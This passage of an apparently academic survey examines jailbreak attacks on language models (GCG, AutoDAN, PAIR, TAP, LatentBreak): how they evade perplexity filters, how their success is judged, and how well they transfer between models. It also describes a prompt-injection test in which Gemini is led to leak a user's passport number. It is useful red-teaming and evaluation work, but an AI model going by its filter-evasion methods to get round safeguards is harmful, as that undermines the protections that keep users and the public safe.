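As α rose, the attack's success rate soon fell below that of the requests without a suffix. At α = 0.1, about the highest value at which the attack remained effective, almost all its prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share of prompts that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. A 5-token suffix did worse than a 10-token one on both measures.

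In image recognition, attackers had routinely beaten detectors by adding the detector to their objective. Jain and colleagues found it notable that this didn't work against the perplexity filter, but they left open whether the filter was strong or the available search methods were weak.

### How the AutoDAN prompts passed

Liu and colleagues followed Jain and colleagues in setting a perplexity threshold from AdvBench requests, and rejected any message that exceeded it. The table shows success rates before and after filtering.

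| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| GCG | 0.97 → 0.39 | 0.98 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.00 |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

AutoDAN's success rates with and without the filter are identical to four decimal places, so the filter apparently didn't stop any prompt that would otherwise have succeeded. This fits the prompts' average perplexities, which ranged from 39 to 54 on the three models. The original DAN prompt scored 23, so the search made the text somewhat less predictable, but far too little to trigger this filter.

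More surprisingly, about 40% of GCG's attacks survived on Vicuna and Guanaco, although Jain and colleagues had stopped nearly all of them. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues let GCG stop as soon as it succeeded. GCG starts with a row of filler characters that is easy for a language model to predict, and on a weak model the search may succeed while much of that row is still in place. On Llama 2, where no GCG prompt survived, the search has to run longer, which would leave little of the filler.

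Zhu and colleagues used a stricter filter. They collected more than 20,000 user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and set the threshold at 884, which 10% of those prompts exceeded. They scored only the suffix, so a fluent request couldn't lower the perplexity. This favors the defender, who in practice wouldn't know where the suffix begins. The table shows how often suffixes generated using 25 requests succeeded on unseen requests.

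| Target model | GCG | GCG with a perplexity penalty | Gradient AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96.4% → 0% | 86.9% → 21.1% | 88.0% → 88.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96.0% → 0% | 87.2% → 69.6% | 89.3% → 89.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 100% → 0% | 94.0% → 78.7% | 95.5% → 95.5% |

The results in the middle column qualify Jain and colleagues' finding that a perplexity penalty makes GCG ineffective. On Guanaco, GCG with the penalty still succeeded on 69.6% of requests after filtering, compared with 28% for requests without an adversarial suffix. Pythia answers most requests even without a suffix, so its results are weak evidence of how well the attack works.

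The suffixes that gradient AutoDAN generated on Vicuna had an average perplexity of 12, while the median for the ShareGPT prompts was 126. A perplexity filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that no such filter can effectively defend against the attack.

The comparison between 12 and 126 is biased in AutoDAN's favor. A suffix follows a request that makes its first words easier to predict, whereas an ordinary prompt has no text before it. The search also used Vicuna-7B's probabilities to make the text predictable, and the filter used a larger model from the same family. This second advantage explains only part of the gap, because suffixes made using Guanaco and Pythia also scored well below the median, at 42 and 63.

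Zhu and colleagues tested only a filter that averages perplexity over the suffix, so the conclusion about all perplexity filters went further than the evidence. Their own filter would probably have stopped some of the attack's suffixes on Llama 2, where the most successful ones had an average perplexity of 769, close to the threshold of 884.

### The worst ten tokens

In October 2025, Mura and colleagues tested genetic AutoDAN against a detector that measures perplexity in a sliding window of 10 tokens and flags a prompt if any window exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.5% of 600 benign prompts from three public datasets. The attacks covered 159 HarmBench requests and 13 target models.

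With the detector in place, AutoDAN's success rate was 0% on all 13 models, though it had already been 0% on five of them, including Llama-2-7B-Chat. Among the other eight, it fell from 94.3% on Mistral-7B, 89.3% on Vicuna-13B and 78.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. When Mura and colleagues instead averaged perplexity over the whole prompt, AutoDAN's success rate did not change on any model.

They attribute the difference to the long, fluent template text that makes up most of an AutoDAN prompt and keeps the average low even if some places are odd. The prompts averaged between 622 and 1,531 tokens depending on the target, compared with 15 to 20 for the bare request.

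Dilution is a better explanation for attacks that combine a long template with a gibberish suffix, one of which Mura and colleagues also tested. Genetic AutoDAN adds no gibberish suffix, so any spikes must come from the template text. The word stage could cause some of them by swapping in a synonym that doesn't fit its sentence. The runs also used open models instead of GPT-4 to reword prompts, which may have left rougher text.

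The choice of scoring model explains much more. Mura and colleagues tried 13 models as the scorer, with the same window and false-positive rate. Without a filter, AutoDAN's success rate averaged 29.1% across the targets. With 11 of the scorers, it still averaged between 22.4% and 29.1%. Only Mistral-7B-RR and Llama-3-8B-RR stopped nearly all of the attacks, reducing the average to 1.2% and zero, respectively. Mura and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-RR for the headline result because it did best in this comparison.

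These two models share a defence called circuit breakers. Developers train such a model to disrupt its own processing when its internal activity resembles the activity that produces harmful answers. Its next-token predictions may become erratic while it reads a jailbreak, which would raise the perplexity of even well-written text. If so, the detector works largely because the scorer reacts to jailbreaks, and a high score doesn't mean the prose is unnatural.

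One of Mura and colleagues' examples supports this explanation. They scored prompts that several attacks had produced for the same request, a false claim about the safety of cigarettes. With Llama-3-8B-RR as the scorer, the highest window scores were:

| Prompt | Highest window perplexity |
|---|---|
| Bare request | 85 |
| PAIR | 968 |
| TAP | 2,471 |
| GCG | about 324,000 |
| Genetic AutoDAN | about 1,280,000 |

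AutoDAN's readable prompt scored about four times as high as GCG's gibberish, which would be strange if the score measured only fluency. But this is a single example, and a formatting glitch in the AutoDAN prompt could have produced its peak. A better test would use the same model to score harmless role-play prompts of similar length and style. Low scores would mean the scorer was responding to something specific to jailbreaks, while high scores would make the detector unusable for people who write long creative prompts.

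The detector also reduced the success of PAIR and TAP, whose prompts read naturally. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR's success rate fell from 66.0% to 18.9% and TAP's from 70.0% to 14.5%.

Mura and colleagues built the detector to show that their own attack, LatentBreak, could avoid it. LatentBreak replaces some words of the request with near-synonyms and adds no template or suffix, so on most models it lengthens the prompt by no more than a third. On Vicuna-13B, the detector reduced its success rate only from 74.8% to 66.7%. AutoDAN ran with its default settings, so the 0% doesn't show how it would do if its search also rejected prompts that the detector flags.

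### Whether long benign prompts would fail too

A filter that judges a prompt by its highest-scoring stretch is more likely to flag a long benign prompt than a short one. A 20-token prompt contains two separate stretches of 10 tokens, and a 950-token prompt contains 95. If each stretch of benign text has a 0.25% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the rest, the filter would flag about 0.5% of the short prompts and 21% of the long ones. Overlapping windows and differences between writers change the exact numbers, but the filter still flags long prompts more often.

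Mura and colleagues report a single false-positive rate for all 600 prompts, so a low overall rate could hide a high rate among the longest. Even so, length alone doesn't explain their AutoDAN result. Most of the successful AutoDAN prompts still passed when the 11 other scorers used the same kind of window at the same false-positive rate, so a length effect would have to be specific to the two models with circuit breakers.

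Averaging over the whole prompt can have the opposite bias, against short prompts, because they give the scorer little context to predict from. When Gemma-7B scored the prompts sent to it, the whole-prompt filter reduced LatentBreak's success from 59.8% to zero and left AutoDAN's at 32.7%. It also stopped the bare requests that Gemma would have answered. Switching from averages to windows may therefore change which prompt lengths the filter penalises, as well as how well it detects gibberish.

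Mura and colleagues report the false-positive rate inconsistently. Their text and several tables give 0.5%, but the captions of the two main results tables give "0.5", which would mean half of all benign prompts. The 0.5% figure is almost certainly right, since nearly all the successful bare requests passed the detector. It corresponds to three prompts out of 600, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%.

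### Counting pairs of tokens

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues wanted a measure of fluency that doesn't change with the scoring model. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, they replaced the neural network with counts. They took about a trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers, code and Reddit, and counted how often each token follows each other token. These pairs are called bigrams. The probability of token b after token a is then

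P(b | a) = count(a followed by b) / count(a)

They add one to every count, so that a pair absent from the data doesn't get a probability of zero. An 8-token window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

( 1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇ )^(1/7)

An attack counts as a success only if it gets a harmful answer and every 8-token window of its prompt has a perplexity below 38,276. About 99.9% of the prompts in a separate set of ordinary instructions meet that limit. The limit isn't comparable with Zhu and colleagues' 884 because it is calculated with a model that uses only one previous token, and such a model predicts ordinary text much less well.

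The limit allows an occasional very unlikely pair but not a cluster of them. If six of the seven pairs have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh has one in a billion, the window scores about 7,200 and passes. With two one-in-a-billion pairs, it scores about 52,000 and fails.

A defender can also use the counts to see why a prompt fails, by looking up the rare pair and the kind of text it comes from. Boreiko and colleagues found, for example, that GCG prompts adapted to the filter relied unusually heavily on pairs from Reddit.

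The filter flags far more natural text in some languages than in others. It rejected one of 300 HarmBench requests in English. After translation, it rejected 68.7% in Finnish, 52.3% in Polish, 37.7% in French and 29.0% in German, but none in Chinese or Korean. The low rates for some languages may come from the tokenizer, which probably breaks unfamiliar scripts into small pieces that often occur together. A service with users in many countries couldn't deploy the filter unchanged.

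Boreiko and colleagues first ran the filter on unmodified attacks. It stopped nearly all the prompts from GCG and a random-search attack that combines a hand-written template with an optimised string. It had little effect on AutoDAN and the other attacks designed for fluency. They then adapted each attack to the filter. The adapted genetic AutoDAN discarded any new candidate that exceeded the limit, and the adapted GCG considered only token swaps that stayed within it. The table gives average success over ten models, all with a protective system prompt.

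| Attack | No filter | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GCG | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Once the attackers adapted to the filter, the gibberish attacks lost little of their success, and GCG still succeeded more often than AutoDAN. Readability is therefore less of an advantage than it appeared in 2023, when the filters were tested against an unmodified GCG. Success rates also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Without a filter, genetic AutoDAN's success rate was between 0.61 and 0.69 on three of the ten models and no more than 0.15 on the other seven. Adapting to the filter lowered the rate on those three to between 0.50 and 0.64. Some of its successful prompts had evidently contained windows of text that exceeded the perplexity limit, which weakly supports Mura and colleagues'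 claim about local spikes.

These results seem to contradict Jain and colleagues, whose adapted GCG failed. Boreiko and colleagues attribute that failure to a weak attack and say it created a false sense of security. To test this, they adapted their random search to a windowed filter that used the target model's own perplexity, as Jain and colleagues' filter had, and ran it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 50 requests. The search succeeded on 62% of requests, the same as under the bigram filter, compared with 90% without a filter. It needed about seven times as much computation with the model-based filter as without a filter. Boreiko and colleagues dismiss this as obscurity rather than security, although a defender might still value the extra computation required of an attacker.

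The search method is only part of the explanation, because the thresholds also differed greatly. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter allowed about 91% of benign prompts through, while Boreiko and colleagues allowed 99.9%. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their bigram filter to allow 95%, they struggled to exceed a 25% attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat with random search. Both groups may be right about their own filters, since a strict filter hinders attackers who adapt to it but also flags many benign prompts.

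Boreiko and colleagues found that prompts made on an open model under stricter perplexity limits still transferred about as well to most of the GPT models and strong open models they tried. They take this as support for providers setting perplexity limits, and point out that NVIDIA recommends such a check for production systems. The result seems to be evidence against such limits, since an attacker could meet the stricter limit without losing much effect on other models.

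### Filtering retrieved text at Google

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a perplexity filter on a commercial model against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In this Google DeepMind test, an attacker used a prompt injection in a retrieved calendar entry to try to make Gemini 2.0 copy a user's passport number into a calendar event that the attacker could read. The model ran without the additional safeguards that Google adds in its products.

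The filter scored the retrieved text, with a threshold that flagged 1% of benign examples. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though Shi and colleagues had built it against an undefended model and did not try to evade the filter. They used three attack methods, including a version of TAP. They expected the filter to help only against the method that appends a string of random tokens, because the other two produce natural language without significant spikes in perplexity.

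This agrees with most results on jailbreaks, where ordinary scoring models rarely separate fluent attacks from ordinary text at a tolerable false-positive rate. It also makes Mura and colleagues' result look more unusual, because their detector stopped most of TAP's successful prompts while flagging even fewer benign ones. The tasks and attack prompts differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scoring model.

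### What low perplexity establishes

A low perplexity score means that a particular model, given a particular context, predicted the text well on average. This is good reason to expect the prompt to pass a similar filter, but weaker evidence that a person would find the text meaningful, because a long row of the same punctuation mark is also easy to predict.

Low perplexity also doesn't make a prompt harder to detect by other means. When Zhu and colleagues sent their prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service in 2023, the service first checked each one for harmful content. It let through 90.0% of the prompts with GCG's gibberish suffixes and 79.4% of those with AutoDAN's readable ones, which means it stopped about twice the share of AutoDAN prompts. AutoDAN was still far more successful overall because its suffixes were better at making the model comply. On GPT-3.5, 58.9%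 of its attacks got past every stage, compared with 12.8% of GCG's.

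## How success is counted, and how AutoDAN fares when retested

An attack's success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran genetic AutoDAN against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using 50 AdvBench requests. The attack succeeded on 86% of them when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, on 46% when a language model graded the answers, and on 16% when a trained classifier did.

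### Ways of judging a reply

The way to count successes that takes the least computation is to check each reply for refusal phrases. Zhu and colleagues looked for 13 phrases at the start of a reply, while Liu and colleagues looked for 28 anywhere in it. The longer list includes the word "illegal", so a model that answers in full and then warns that the act is illegal counts as having refused. A reply that opens "As a pirate" also counts as a refusal under the shorter list, which includes "As a", even if the rest of the reply complies. Both methods count off-topic replies as successes if they don't match a listed phrase.

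The measured success rate also depends on the length of the reply. If the rule searches the whole reply for refusal phrases, cutting the reply short can only raise the rate, because there is less text in which a refusal phrase could appear. *HarmBench* reports that the number of tokens generated could change success rates by up to 30% under phrase matching, and that earlier papers had not standardized this number.

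A language-model judge reads the reply, usually along with the request, and answers a question about it. The wording of that question can affect the verdict. Zhu and colleagues tried two prompts with GPT-4. In the short one, they asked only whether a text was harmful, without showing the request. They included the request and a worked example in the long one.

A classifier is a smaller model trained on labelled replies. It takes little compute to run, and its classifications stay the same over time, whereas a company can change a commercial model without notice. But it can fail badly on replies that differ from its training data.

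Human labels are the usual standard for checking the other judges, but people also find some replies hard to classify. Two of the researchers behind gradient AutoDAN labelled 600 replies and found 48 ambiguous, counting each of these as half a success. In one, the model had responded to a request for a fake news story that would cause panic with a report of small green creatures on Mars, which might alarm some readers and amuse others.

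### How closely the judges match people

The 600 replies came from combining ten of gradient AutoDAN's suffixes with 20 new requests and sending them to three models. The table shows the share that each judge counted as successful.

| Target | People | Refusal phrases | GPT-4, long prompt | GPT-4, short prompt | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 85.8% | 97.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 5.5% |
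| GPT-3.5 | 56.8% | 73.0% | 58.0% | 45.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 23.5% | 14.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Phrase matching overstated success by 11, 16 and 13 percentage points compared with the human labels. Zhu and colleagues give gaps of 10, 15 and 9 in their text, where they compare phrase matching with GPT-4's verdicts using the long prompt. They concluded that phrase matching is a reasonable, cheap substitute for better judges. That conclusion is fair for Vicuna, but on GPT-4 phrase matching more than doubled the measured success rate.

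They also report F1 scores, which combine the share of counted successes that are real with the share of real successes that the judge counts. Phrase matching had an F1 of 90% on Vicuna, 85% on GPT-3.5 and 51% on GPT-4. Most of Vicuna's replies were real successes, so a judge that called every reply a success would have scored higher, at about 92%. On GPT-4, where real successes were rare, false ones made up a much larger share of the successes that phrase matching counted.

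Even GPT-4 with the long prompt had an F1 of only 53% when classifying replies from GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a more capable model often starts to comply with a request and then shifts to something harmless, which makes its replies harder to classify.

Liu and colleagues ran a smaller check in which five people voted on 50 replies that Llama 2 had given to GCG's prompts. The check did not cover AutoDAN's own output. GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote on 90% of the replies, and phrase matching agreed with it on 76%.

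As a baseline for both figures, a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with people 86% of the time, because people found only seven successes in the 50 cases. Phrase matching also counted seven successes, but it disagreed with people on 12 cases, so only one of its seven can have been among those that people found. GPT-4 counted 12 successes and disagreed with people on five cases, so it must have found all seven real successes and added five false ones.

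The choice of judge model also matters. GPT-3.5, given the same task, agreed with people on only 24% of the replies. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the judge's own content filter blocked the text, which may have contributed to the low agreement.

### What HarmBench and StrongREJECT changed

*HarmBench* standardised the test. It fixes the length of replies at 512 tokens and has the model always pick its most likely next token, so that repeated runs give the same reply. Its written rules count an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if its code has bugs, because the aim is to measure the safeguards separately from the model's skill. Vague replies, and replies that discuss the request without carrying it out, don't count.

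HarmBench's main judge is a version of Llama-2-13B-Chat trained on verdicts from GPT-4. On about 600 labelled replies, it agreed with people 93% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4 using PAIR's judging prompt and 70% for phrase matching. Mazeika and colleagues also tested the judges on random harmless paragraphs. Phrase matching got only 28% of these right and counted the rest as jailbreaks, while the new judge got 98% right. The 93% figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned their GPT-4 instructions on the same labelled replies.

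*HarmBench* also provides a separate judge for attackers to use during a search, whereas in the original tests of PAIR and TAP the same judge guided the search and scored the results.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, took a different approach and graded the quality of the answer. They found that existing judges significantly overstated success compared with people. In their scheme, a refusal scores zero. Any other reply gets a rating from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and another for how convincing it is (c), which combine as

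score = (s + c − 2) / 8

A fairly convincing but vague reply, with s = 2 and c = 4, scores 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues counted only scores above 0.5 as successes, so they would have treated it as a failure. Under *HarmBench*'s rules it might count as a success if the model had clearly tried to comply. A developer checking whether refusals hold cares about the attempt, but the quality of the answer is more relevant to estimating how much an attacker gains.

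### Genetic AutoDAN on Llama 2

The 0.61 that Liu and colleagues reported on Llama-2-7B-Chat has not held up well. The table shows *HarmBench*'s results on its 200 standard requests, which resemble AdvBench's.

| Target | Bare request | GCG | Genetic AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 7.0% | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 21.5% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
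| Zephyr-7B | 83.0% | 90.5% | 97.5% |

AutoDAN was among the strongest attacks on models with little safety training. Across all the text requests, it beat GCG on 10 of the 19 open models tested against both. On Llama 2, it did no better than sending the request unaltered.

AutoDAN's overall success rate on Vicuna was 66.0% in *HarmBench*, compared with 98% originally, and the choice of requests explains much of the difference. The *HarmBench* average includes 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which are judged more strictly, by whether the output contains the actual text. AutoDAN succeeded on 1% of them. But the mix of requests can't explain its 0.5% success rate on Llama 2, because the rate was the same on the standard requests alone.

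A stricter judge doesn't fully explain the drop either. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the replies from their own tests, AutoDAN's success rate against Llama 2 rose to 66%. With the same change of requests and judge, GCG's rate fell only from 45% to 34.5%, so something must have affected AutoDAN in particular.

A system prompt may explain the almost-zero success rate, since Liu and colleagues ran Llama 2 without one and had poor results with a robust one. This remains a hypothesis because *HarmBench*'s description of its Llama 2 models doesn't mention a system prompt. The use of Mixtral instead of GPT-4 to reword prompts is a less likely explanation. The sentences-only version in the original ablation reached 0.42 without any rewording by GPT-4, so a weaker rewording model should not reduce the rate to almost zero.

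Other tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat gave results close to either the original 0.61 or zero. Guo and colleagues got 60% and 66%, while Mura and colleagues got 0%. Nguyen and colleagues got 4% when they judged success by refusal phrases and 0% with their other two judges, even though they gave the search a generous 100 rounds with 256 candidates each. This split suggests that the groups set up the model differently, and the system prompt is the obvious thing to check. The original result was probably real under its own conditions, but it is a poor guide to how Llama 2 behaves under others.

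GCG seems less sensitive to this. Zhu and colleagues note that Zou and colleagues tested Llama 2 with its earlier, non-empty default system prompt, and their shared suffix still worked on 84% of new requests. This fits the idea that gradients give a search some direction even when the model refuses every candidate.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

Nguyen and colleagues also tested both attacks on Vicuna and Qwen3.

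| Attack and target | Refusal phrases | Language-model grader | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic AutoDAN, Vicuna-7B | 100% | 64% | 4% |
| GCG, Vicuna-7B | 90% | 34% | 36% |
| Genetic AutoDAN, Qwen3-8B | 86% | 46% | 16% |
| GCG, Qwen3-8B | 74% | 28% | 24% |

The classifier reverses the ranking, but its results deserve little weight because it appears to be the one that counted 5.5% of Vicuna's replies as successes when people counted 85.8%. The grader followed StrongREJECT's instructions but used a different model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy at this task nobody had checked against human judgments. GCG also ran for only 250 rounds, half its usual number. Despite these limitations, the results suggest that genetic AutoDAN still works on at least one much newer open model, which gave no passing answers to the bare requests.

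The number of attempts can matter as much as the judge. Many studies count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. Nguyen and colleagues tested this effect by sending Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak and a common default setting for randomness. Every request produced at least one reply without a refusal phrase, and half produced at least one that the grader counted as a success. With only one reply per request, neither the refusal-phrase check nor the grader had found any successes.

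Some of that 50% may be judging error, since repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless reply in 100 as a success, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Nguyen and colleagues did find incoherent and unrelated text among the replies. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

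It is hard to give different attacks equal budgets. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, AutoDAN's finished prompt got one reply per request, while PAIR could collect nine. But AutoDAN could score up to 25,600 candidates before producing that prompt. Matching the number of final replies would help AutoDAN, and matching the total computation would help PAIR.

### Whether readable prompts transfer better

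Both AutoDAN papers report better transfer to OpenAI's models than GCG achieved, with refusal phrases as the judge.

| Prompts and source model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic AutoDAN, made on Vicuna | 71% | not reported |
| Genetic AutoDAN, made on Llama 2 | 66% | 0.8% |
| GCG in the same study, made on Llama 2 | 17% | below 0.1% |
| Gradient AutoDAN, made on Vicuna | 66% | 29% |
| GCG in the same study, made on Vicuna | 17% | 0% |

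The two sets of results aren't comparable, although the gradient method appears far better on GPT-4. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and June 2023 version of GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues used versions hosted on Microsoft's Azure, where a filter blocked about a fifth of AutoDAN's prompts before they reached the model. The GPT-4 prompts also came from different source models, and Liu and colleagues checked the whole reply against a longer list of phrases, which made success harder to achieve.

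The 29% is also too high. In Zhu and colleagues' labelled sample, phrase matching counted 23.5% of GPT-4's replies as successes and people counted 10.5%. If the same ratio applied here, the true rate would be about 13%.

The original DAN prompt, which seeds genetic AutoDAN, worked on only 0.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, but the versions evolved from it on Llama 2 worked on 66%. The seed's generality therefore can't explain the transfer by itself. OpenAI may have trained GPT-3.5 against DAN's particular wording, which would fit Shen and colleagues' finding that small wording changes revived blocked prompts.

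Liu and colleagues took the prompts AutoDAN made on each of three open models, Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama 2, and tried them on the other two. The prompts worked on 71% to 74% of requests to Vicuna or Guanaco, compared with 12% to 14% for GCG's prompts. On Llama 2 they worked on only 6%, compared with 2% to 3% for GCG's.

These comparisons use GCG suffixes made on one model, but Zou and colleagues got their best transfer with suffixes made on several. *HarmBench* includes a stronger version of GCG, with suffixes made on four open models at once. The benchmark didn't transfer AutoDAN's prompts to closed models, but it did transfer readable prompts that TAP had written against GPT-4. The table shows success on the standard requests.

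| Target | Bare request | GCG suffixes | TAP prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 16.5% | 45.6% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 10.0% | 14.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5% | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| Claude 1 | 1.5% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.2% | 7.0% |

The readable prompts did much better on OpenAI's models, but TAP had developed them on GPT-4, which gave it an advantage there. GCG had a similar advantage on Llama-2-70B-Chat, since two of its four source models were smaller versions of that model. Neither attack had used a Google or Anthropic model, and each did better on one of the two companies' models. Readable prompts often transfer well, but the source and target models seem to matter about as much as readability. A cleaner test would develop readable and unreadable prompts on the same models, using the same requests.

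### Frontier models in 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The study used neither of the attacks named AutoDAN, but it did use closely related ones.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial run) | not run |
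| One-off persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The fixed disguises included encodings, requests split into pieces and a DAN-style role-play. They almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two models. PAIR and TAP succeeded most often, usually within one or two revisions.

This suggests that an unmodified DAN prompt is now close to useless against these models. It is unknown whether a prompt that AutoDAN evolved on an open model would do better when transferred to them.

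Franco had five models from five companies review every apparent success, and counted it only if at least four rated the reply harmful. For PAIR on Opus 4.8, this removed about 85% of the successes that the attack's own scorer had recorded. The judges' standards differed, with Gemini 3.8 Flash rating 20% of the reviewed replies harmful and the other four rating between 58% and 67% harmful.

The two attacks tried on all three models succeeded most often against the newest, Fable 5.1. This may be partly because Franco used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1 and a different scorer to guide TAP. Persuasion had a success rate of 7.6% against Fable 5.1 and 0.4% against Fable 5, but the study can't show how much of that difference came from the target model.

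Franco leads the laboratory that develops HackAgent, the attack software used in the study, so the laboratory benefits when the software is shown to find weaknesses. The strict panel and the open account of what changed between rounds make the study more credible. However, its description of the models as "reliably breakable" is too strong, since the most successful attack failed on more than 91% of requests. The confirmed jailbreaks also differ widely in severity, because the requests range from child exploitation to legal advice and trademark misuse. Even so, an automated attack that succeeds on 5% to 9% of requests exposes a real weakness in a service that anyone can query repeatedly.

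### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, an effect sometimes called the jailbreak tax. They offer this as the reason earlier judges overstated success, since a model may stop refusing and still give an answer of little use to the attacker.

The clearest example in Nguyen and colleagues' test is an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% according to the grader. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

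Replies to genetic AutoDAN's prompts did better with the grader, but many still failed. On Qwen3, 43 of 50 replies contained no refusal phrase, but at least 20 of those 43 failed the grader. On Vicuna, none of the 50 replies contained a refusal phrase, but 18 failed the grader.

A wrong answer can still score well on StrongREJECT, because the scale gives higher scores to answers that are specific and convincing. Zhu and colleagues' labellers had the same difficulty with technical replies that they lacked the expertise to check. To measure the loss of ability properly, researchers need tasks with verifiable answers, so that they can compare a model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak. The size of the loss could also differ between models, so a result from early 2024 may not apply to much more capable ones.

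## Text-rewriting attacks on classifiers and what AutoDAN shares with them

Researchers were rewording text to cause errors in language models years before chatbots were trained to refuse requests. Their usual target was a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. The attacker rewords a text so that the classifier labels it differently but a human reader would not. Both AutoDAN methods reuse search methods from this work.

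The condition about the human reader makes the problem hard. If an attacker changes "a good film" to "a bad film" and the classifier switches from positive to negative, the classifier is right and the attack has failed. In image recognition, attackers can meet the condition by changing each pixel too little for anyone to notice. Readers can see any change of wording, so attackers who rewrite text need rules about which changes are acceptable.

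### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) reimplements 16 published attacks in one software library and describes each by its goal, constraints, transformation and search method. One example starts from the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor", which a classifier rates as positive with 99% confidence.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
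| Goal | When the attack has succeeded | The label is no longer "positive" |
| Constraints | Which rewordings are valid | Similar meaning, same part of speech, no changes to words like "the" |
| Transformation | Which changes the attack can try | Replacing a word with a near-synonym |
| Search | Which changes to try, and in what order | Starting with the word that matters most to the classifier |

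TextFooler deletes each word in turn and might find that the classifier's confidence falls most without "perfect". It then lists near-synonyms, perhaps "spotless", "ideal" and "perfection". "Perfection" fails the constraints because it is a noun. The program tries the others, and the classifier rates "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence. The attack has succeeded because a person would still read the sentence as praise.

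New attacks often change only one or two of these parts. For example, Morris and colleagues point out that TextFooler could attack a translation model if its goal became changing every word in the translation. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the same four parts to compare attacks that change individual tokens.

### Genetic search over synonyms

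Five years before genetic AutoDAN, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked classifiers with a genetic algorithm. The population is 60 versions of one text, and a version's fitness is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. To change a word, the program takes four steps:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms and skipping common ones such as "a" and "to".
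2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) where synonyms lie close together, and discard any that are too far away.
3. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, according to a language model.
4. Choose the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

In each generation, the program keeps the best version unchanged. To fill the other places, it picks parents at random, with probability proportional to their fitness. Each child takes each word from one parent or the other at random, and the program then changes one more word. For example, if the original is "a boring film with a weak plot", the parents might be "a dull film with a feeble plot" and "a boring movie with a weak plot". One possible child is "a dull movie with a weak plot".

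This word-by-word crossover works because every version has either the original word or a substitute in each position. In genetic AutoDAN, GPT-4 rewords whole prompts, so the words no longer line up and crossover has to exchange whole sentences. The two algorithms are otherwise similar, since both keep the best candidates, favour fitter parents and replace words with near-synonyms.

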